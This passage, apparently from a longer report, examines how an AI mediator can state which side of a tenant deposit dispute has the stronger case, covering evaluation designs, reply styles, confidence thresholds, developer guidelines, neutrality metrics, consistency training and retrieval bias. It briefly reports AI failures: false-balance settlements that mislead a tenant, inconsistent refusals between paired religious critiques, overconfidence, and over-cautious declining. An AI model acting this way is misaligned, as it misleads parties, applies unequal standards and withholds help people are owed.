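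An expert with the photographs, the invoice and the deposit rules could see that the $1,000 settlement is $800 too low, but experts catch this only if researchers ask about it. Yun and colleagues asked experts how far simulated parties had come to agree, and Wei and colleagues asked eight experienced mediators whether each mediation was complete. The $1,000 settlement would pass both tests. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare simulated mediations with versions written by people, including on whether the solution was lawful. The experts saw no difference in 19 of 20 disputes. But a tenant may lawfully accept $1,000, so experts answering this question could still miss the error. They would have to estimate what a court would award, compare it with the settlement, and know whether the tenant understood the difference.

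### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the merits separately from the parties' power and eloquence. Researchers could prepare three versions of the deposit file, with housing lawyers confirming expected awards to the tenant of $500, $1,000 and $1,800. In each version, the tenant would demand $2,000 and the landlord would offer nothing. Researchers would test every version with each party as the more powerful one and, independently, as the more skilful writer, giving 12 combinations. Because the midpoint is correct in the $1,000 version, researchers could also detect a mediator that avoids the midpoint on principle.

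The researchers could then estimate:

settlement = a + b × expected award + c × power + d × eloquence

Power is 1 if the tenant is the more powerful party, and eloquence is 1 if the tenant is the better writer; otherwise each is 0. If settlements follow the merits, b is 1 and the other three numbers are 0. If the mediator always splits the difference, a is $1,000 and b is 0. If the mediator starts from the merits and moves 30% of the way to the midpoint, b is 0.7 and the settlements are $650, $1,000 and $1,560.

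Power can affect a settlement even if the mediator does nothing wrong, so the experiment would need comparison groups with no mediator and with trained human mediators. Both sides should face the same hearing costs, and anyone who walks away should be paid what a court would have awarded, less those costs. After the talks, the researchers should ask each party privately what a court would probably do. A tenant who settles for $1,560 while expecting a court to award $1,800 has chosen to accept less, but one who thinks $1,560 is the most a judge would order may have been misled. This question would also work for a facilitative mediator, which never states its own view.

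No published study appears to combine these elements, though several contain some of them. Li and colleagues varied signs of power in disputes between consumers and merchants, but people made the judgments. Suttle and Lillis varied the skill of the advocates in real appeals, but their models ruled on the cases instead of mediating. Yun and colleagues have the most suitable design for a simulation. They change one feature of a dispute at a time, such as the parties' emotional reactivity, their culture or the length of their shared history, and run each version with and without a mediator. They could vary the merits of the case and the parties' power in the same way if each scenario had an expected award.

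Lawyers could also add an estimated award to each of the real disputes that Chen and colleagues simulated. A simulation using these estimates would be an inexpensive first test. It would not replace the experiment with people, because a model playing the tenant has nothing at stake and may give in or hold out when a real tenant would not.

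## How an AI mediator can say that one side has the stronger case

An AI mediator that has read the deposit file has to decide how much of its view to share with the landlord and the tenant. It could share nothing, predict the exact dollar amount of the judgment, or do something in between. The right choice depends on its role, what the parties have agreed to, and how likely it is to be wrong.

### Five replies in the deposit case

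The most cautious reply gives both parties the same information without saying whose case is stronger. The AI could write: "In a California deposit case, the landlord has to prove any damage beyond ordinary wear and tear and send an itemised statement with bills. Below are the three deductions and the documents each of you has sent me. What would each of you propose?" This suits a facilitative mediator. The reply includes the rule about proof, which helps only the tenant, because leaving it out would help only the landlord. But a tenant who has never been to court may not connect the rule with the missing carpet bill.

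The AI could instead ask each party hard questions in a private session. It could ask the landlord, "What would you show a judge to prove that the carpet was in good condition before the tenant moved in?" It could ask the tenant, "The landlord has photographs of the door and a $200 invoice. How would you answer them?" A facilitative mediator can ask both questions, and an adviser can use them to prepare a client. But if each party hears only about its own weak point, the tenant may worry about the door without knowing that the landlord has no evidence about the carpet. The AI can avoid this by taking both parties through all three deductions.

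An evaluative mediator can go further and state the support for each claim, item by item:

"The photographs and the carpenter's invoice support the $200 charge for the door, and nothing in the file contradicts them. On the $1,100 charge for the carpet, the landlord says the tenant ruined it, and the tenant says it was already worn. The file contains no photograph or bill for the carpet. The landlord has to prove this charge, so the file does not support it yet. The same applies to the $700 charge for paint. If either of you sends more documents by Friday, I will revise this."

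This is the kind of weight-of-evidence statement that helped audiences in the news experiments. It also suits an AI that assists a human mediator, because the mediator can check each line against the case file. An AI arbitrator could use the same analysis as the reasons for its award.

A fourth reply forecasts the result: "I think a small claims judge would most likely order the return of $1,800, because the landlord has evidence only for the door. A judge who believed the landlord about the carpet would order $700, and one who also believed the landlord about the paint would order nothing. I think both outcomes are unlikely without photographs or bills. A finding of bad faith would raise the sum, but I have seen no evidence of bad faith." This reply suits an evaluative mediator when both parties have asked for a forecast, and an adviser to either party. The forecast must include reasons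 and likelihoods. If the AI said only that the result could be anything from nothing to $1,800, the parties might settle in the middle at $900, which is less than the $1,000 suggested by a reply that ignored the evidence.

Finally, the AI could decline to broker a deal: "I can't help you agree on a figure today. Please speak to a housing adviser before you sign anything. Either of you can also take this to the small claims court, and here is how to start." This would be an overreaction in an ordinary deposit dispute. Whatever the AI's role, declining is a last resort for when one party is under threat or wants unlawful terms. It would also be right if the company running the AI had forbidden it to discuss the law, and the tenant was about to accept $1,000 because they believed tenants have to prove their carpets were worn. Declining isn't neutral either, because the landlord keeps the money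 in the meantime, so the AI should always tell the parties where to go next.

### Assessing the claims without becoming an advocate

The item-by-item reply supports the tenant on $1,800 and the landlord on $200 for the door, so the landlord may well think the AI has taken the tenant's side. But an advocate for the tenant would say as little as possible about the door, whereas the mediator puts it first. The mediator also sends both parties the same text and asks of every charge what evidence supports it and who has to prove it. It comments only on the charges, so "The file does not support the carpet charge" leaves open that the landlord is honest but disorganised.

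After giving its assessment, the mediator must also avoid acting for one party. If the tenant then asks for a letter threatening the landlord with a penalty, the AI should say that it is working for both parties and suggest a separate adviser. An assistant trained to be helpful could easily write the letter instead.

When both parties have agreed to an assessment, the item-by-item reply is the best default because each of them can check and correct it. With a forecast, they have to trust the AI's sense of how judges behave. If they have not agreed to an assessment, the AI should give them the same information without giving its own view.

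### The same replies in two other disputes

The two siblings who disagree about selling their late mother's house have a dispute about values. The two friends who each remember a promise about the $400 sofa have a factual dispute with no evidence.

| Reply | The house | The sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Same information, no view | Works well if both get the same valuation and running costs | Works well if both learn what a used sofa sells for |
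| Hard questions in private | Works if the questions explore reasons and don't demand proof | The AI should ask once about messages or witnesses, then stop |
| Support for each claim | Fits only factual points, such as the cost of a new roof | Works, since nothing supports either memory and equal payments support equal shares |
| Range of outcomes | May show what a court could order, but not whose reasons are better | Can't predict whose memory a judge would believe |
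| Decline and refer | Right only if a sibling is under pressure or needs legal advice | Excessive for a $400 sofa |

The item-by-item reply gives the friends an even answer because the AI looked for evidence and found none on either side. This approach is riskier with the siblings. Suppose the brother has a spreadsheet showing that a sale would earn more, and the sister wants her children to know the house where she grew up. An AI that checked each position for documents might call the brother's case stronger, even though the sister's reason for keeping the house isn't financial. Before it assesses either case, the AI therefore has to work out whether the parties disagree about what happened, what the rules say or what matters.

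### How sure the AI should be before it speaks

Suppose that a wrong assessment does C units of harm, and that silence about a correct one does S units. If the assessment has probability p of being right, speaking costs (1 − p) × C on average and silence costs p × S. Speaking is the better choice when:

p > C ÷ (C + S)

If giving a wrong assessment is four times as harmful as withholding a correct one, then C = 4 and S = 1, and the AI should give its assessment when it is more than 80% confident. At 90% confidence that a judge would reject the carpet charge, the expected harm is 0.4 from speaking and 0.9 from staying silent. In the version of the case with an undated photograph, confidence falls to 50%. The expected harm is then 2 from predicting a winner and 0.5 from staying silent, so the AI should not predict one. It can still say that the photograph leaves the question open, because that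 is a separate statement with its own chance of being right.

Each part of an assessment can pass the 80% test even when the whole does not. Suppose the AI is 95% confident about the door, 90% confident about the carpet, and 90% confident about the paint. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%, so the AI should not announce that a judge will order exactly $1,800. In practice, a judge who rejects one undocumented charge is likely to reject the other, which raises the combined figure, but the AI should still check the total separately.

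The rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Staying silent about the carpet harms the tenant, while wrongly dismissing the carpet charge harms the landlord. A developer who sets a very high confidence threshold to be safe therefore protects whichever party has the weaker claim, at the other's expense. Requiring more confidence before telling the poorer party that its case is weaker would also apply different standards to the two sides. The developer should fix one threshold before anyone knows which side it will favour.

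The harm from a mistake (C) and the harm from silence (S) also depend on how the service works. If the tenant can easily see a free housing adviser, silence does less harm. If both parties can correct a draft before anyone relies on it, a mistake does less harm. Halving C to 2 would lower the threshold to 67%.

The probability has to come from a record of results. A model's own stated confidence is a poor substitute, because the panel of models was 96% confident in an answer that ignored part of the evidence about face masks. An operator could collect past deposit cases, hide the judgments and count how often the AI's assessments matched them. The rule also applies to one dispute at a time, while the same AI may handle thousands. A widely used model with a mistaken idea about carpets could repeat the mistake against every landlord whose case it handles, while a human mediator with the same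 idea would harm only a few.

### What developers tell their models about even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both make balance depend on the kind of question. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells models to emphasise the best-supported position on factual questions. On moral questions, models should generally set out the context without taking a stance, except on fundamental wrongs such as slavery. Whether the landlord has a carpet bill is a factual question. Models may also explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but they should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. The item-by-item reply fits this guidance well, because in it the mediator says that no document supports the carpet charge and does not press the landlord to drop it.

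On legal and medical matters, models should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user feels dizzy when standing up. In the approved answer, the model names and explains the usual cause and says when to see a doctor. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" would break the rule. By analogy, an AI mediator could say "a judge would probably reject the carpet charge, because there is no bill", but "you are legally owed $1,800" would be too definite.

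Some of these rules are only defaults. OpenAI lets developers who build products on its models tell the model to argue one side of an issue, and acknowledges that users may not know. A property company could therefore use the same model that gives balanced answers elsewhere to build an assistant that favours landlords. OpenAI is stricter where people expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT, where outsiders are not allowed to introduce bias that would keep users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI places the duty to apply the same standards to similar cases at the "root" level, and says nobody can override root rules in any conversation.

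The same document warns that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI was writing about politics, but the point is even clearer in the deposit case, where the status quo is that the landlord keeps the $2,000.

Anthropic's request for several perspectives does not apply to a missing bill, because whether a bill is missing is a question of fact. Suggesting $1,000 to keep the peace would also go against Anthropic's rule against placating people. A better reply would be "diplomatically honest," in Anthropic's phrase. The AI can acknowledge that the landlord feels sure about the carpet and still say that nothing in the file proves it.

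Developers have a good reason to be cautious about values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants its models to follow a chain of instructions. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reason is much weaker in a deposit dispute, because the state legislature has already decided who must prove the damage.

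These documents describe how models should behave, but models do not always comply. OpenAI has published tests of its models against the Model Spec, but it describes the test questions as few for the document's scope and the result as a low-resolution view. A good overall score would therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats two people in a dispute. Most of OpenAI's examples of objectivity also involve one person asking about an issue, with no opponent reading the answer.

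### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a way to measure neutrality by asking people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an AI's answer. They discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Of the rest, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap:

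gap = |approval from one side − approval from the other|

The study included 7,434 people in the United States and covered 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each participant gave a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each from 0 to 1, without knowing which model had written it. Answers that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 from that side and just under 0.5 from the other. A "balanced" answer, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length and drew no conclusion, averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. It was the most neutral answer on 60% of the issues. People who disagreed strongly could therefore approve of the same balanced answer, and on average they rated it only slightly lower than one that argued for their own side.

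Some participants complained of false balance. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and a model that sorted their comments found this complaint in 10% of those cases, compared with 6% for the models' ordinary answers and 7% for one-sided ones. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Vouchers are largely a question of values, so this comment may show only that the participant felt certain. False balance can also go unreported, since a tenant who doesn't know the law has no reason to complain about $1,000.

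Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, and they recognise that approval is not the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would tend to make the most neutral answer more accurate, but they leave this question for future work. The effect could occur only if people noticed that an answer had misled them.

The deposit case shows how the measure can go wrong. Suppose the tenant and landlord each give the $1,000 reply 0.6, while the item-by-item reply gets 0.9 from the tenant and 0.3 from the landlord. The parties disagree about which reply is better, so the measure picks the one with the smaller gap between their ratings, the $1,000 reply. The evidence affects the choice only through the parties' opinions of it. A landlord who understood the measure could also push the AI towards a reply that favoured landlords by giving low ratings to every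 reply that favoured the tenant. The survey's participants had no such motive, because their ratings did not affect them.

In mediation, equal approval is more useful as a test of the procedure than of the result. Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Someone who did not know whether they would be the landlord or the tenant in a dispute over charges would have good reason to want a mediator who checked the bills. An AI could therefore ask both parties at the start, "Shall I check each charge for evidence and tell you both what I find?" Even if both approve of this procedure, the result can favour one of them.

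### Consistency training and balanced evidence

Developers can also train a model to treat opposing sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 answered parallel requests to criticise two religions. The model wrote a long critique of Christianity, but refused to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. As with the party-swap test, the bias is visible only when someone compares the two answers.

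The benchmark gives models paired requests about two subjects and scores whether the tone and framing are equally fair to both, and whether the answers actually help. A model that hedges about everything scores well on fairness and badly on helpfulness, while a model that adopts whatever slant the request invites does the reverse. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, the hedging model would give false balance, and the other would tell each party that they were right.

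Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the prompts about tone, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced but empty answer received little reward.

| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
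| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every larger model in the comparison on both scores. Phan and colleagues used one AI judge to train the model and a different one to score these results, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned how to get high scores from the training judge.

A developer would have to adapt the method before applying it to disputes. The reward for balance is highest at the midpoint between a left-leaning sample answer and a right-leaning one, so if the samples were the landlord's and the tenant's accounts of the carpet, the training would reward false balance. A better pair would reverse the parties' positions together with the evidence. In the original case, the landlord claims $1,100 for a carpet but has no photograph or bill. In the mirror image, a tenant claims $1,100 from the landlord for a sofa ruined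 by a leak, and has no photograph or bill either. A consistent model should be equally sceptical of both claims. The party-swap test would not check this, because it changes who tells the story but not who has the unsupported claim.

A fair model can still give a slanted answer if its sources are slanted. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass the few most relevant to the model. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added truthful but one-sided documents to such a collection and asked 210 controversial questions. They scored the answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). When the added documents made up, on average, 18.9% of the documents on each topic, the score was +0.37 if they were in favour and −0.33 if they were against.

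Their remedy gives the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. Both scores then moved to about +0.02. The instruction alone hardly helped, leaving scores of +0.26 and −0.29, because the documents were still missing. Telling an AI mediator to be fair would similarly do little for a tenant whose papers it never read.

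A dispute service could use a quota to decide what the model reads. If a landlord with 3,000 apartments uploads 200 pages and its tenant uploads three, a search for the five most relevant pages may return only the landlord's. Reserving places for each party would prevent this. But it would be a mistake to reserve places for each side of the argument over the carpet charge. When one side has too few documents among the top results, Yang and colleagues' method searches further down the list for more, so it might fill the landlord's places with general articles about tenants who ruin carpets. They designed the method for questions on which both sides have real support. In a deposit dispute, the AI should read everything both parties have sent and be free to report that one of them has sent nothing about the carpet.

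### If the weaker party walks out

A landlord who reads that the file does not support $1,800 of the deductions may leave, and a mediator can't settle a dispute with only one party. The survey by Stray and colleagues gives this objection some support, since approval was much lower when an answer argued for the other side. But people who liked a balanced answer praised impartiality, even in disagreement with the user's view, in 40% of their comments, as classified by a model. Those answers never told anyone they were wrong, however, and the participants had no money at stake.

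If the landlord walks out, the tenant can still sue and expect $650 more than the $1,000 deal would have paid. A mediation is not worth saving if it continues only because the tenant is misinformed. But settling at $1,800 would save each party the $150 cost of a hearing, so the AI should try to keep the landlord in the conversation. It can start with the door, where the landlord is right, and invite more documents before it mentions any total. It can also truthfully point out that losing in court would probably cost the landlord $150 more than paying $1,800 now.

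### If the model is wrong

A model's verdict can change when someone retells the same story or asks for the answer in another format, so parties have reason to distrust a single assessment. A service can reverse the order of the parties' statements and withhold any conclusion that changes, but a stable conclusion may still be wrong. The parties should therefore see a draft and be able to correct it, and a person should review any item still in dispute.

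The AI should revise its draft when it receives a document, rule or argument it had missed, but not when a party just repeats an objection more forcefully, because that would give the more stubborn party an advantage. It should also say what it has not seen. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on being clear about capabilities and limits, and an important limit here is that the AI has not seen the apartment in person.

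An AI mediator can misjudge the claims even if it doesn't state its assessment. If it suggests $1,000 without one, neither party can check how it judged the claims behind that figure. The landlord could at least see and correct a stated mistake about the carpet bill.

### If the assessment replaces the parties' own choice

People may give an AI's assessment more weight than it deserves, especially if they think it is objective. A tenant who would have accepted $1,500 to stay on good terms with the landlord may feel foolish taking that amount after the AI gives a higher figure. The landlord may feel that the AI has already decided the case.

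The AI can reduce this danger by keeping the forecast separate from the decision. In an OpenAI example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved answer helps the user think it through and says that only they can decide, while "Honestly? Yes" is treated as overstepping. The tenant faces a similar choice about whether to take $1,700 today. The AI can say what a judge would probably order, then ask what else matters to the tenant. It should not say which offer to accept. ABA Opinion 518 similarly bars lawyer-mediators from telling a party that a settlement is in their best interest. The AI could also ask both parties to write down their own view of each charge before they see its assessment, so they can compare the two.

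Withholding the assessment would not protect the tenant's choice either, because the tenant can't make an informed choice without knowing who has to prove the damage.

The hardest case is when the tenant wants an assessment and the landlord refuses. Giving the assessment to the tenant alone would make the AI the tenant's adviser, and giving it to both would break the terms on which the landlord agreed to take part. The AI can still tell both parties who has to prove the damage and which documents are in the file. It should then refer the tenant to an adviser and pause the negotiation until the tenant has had time to see one.
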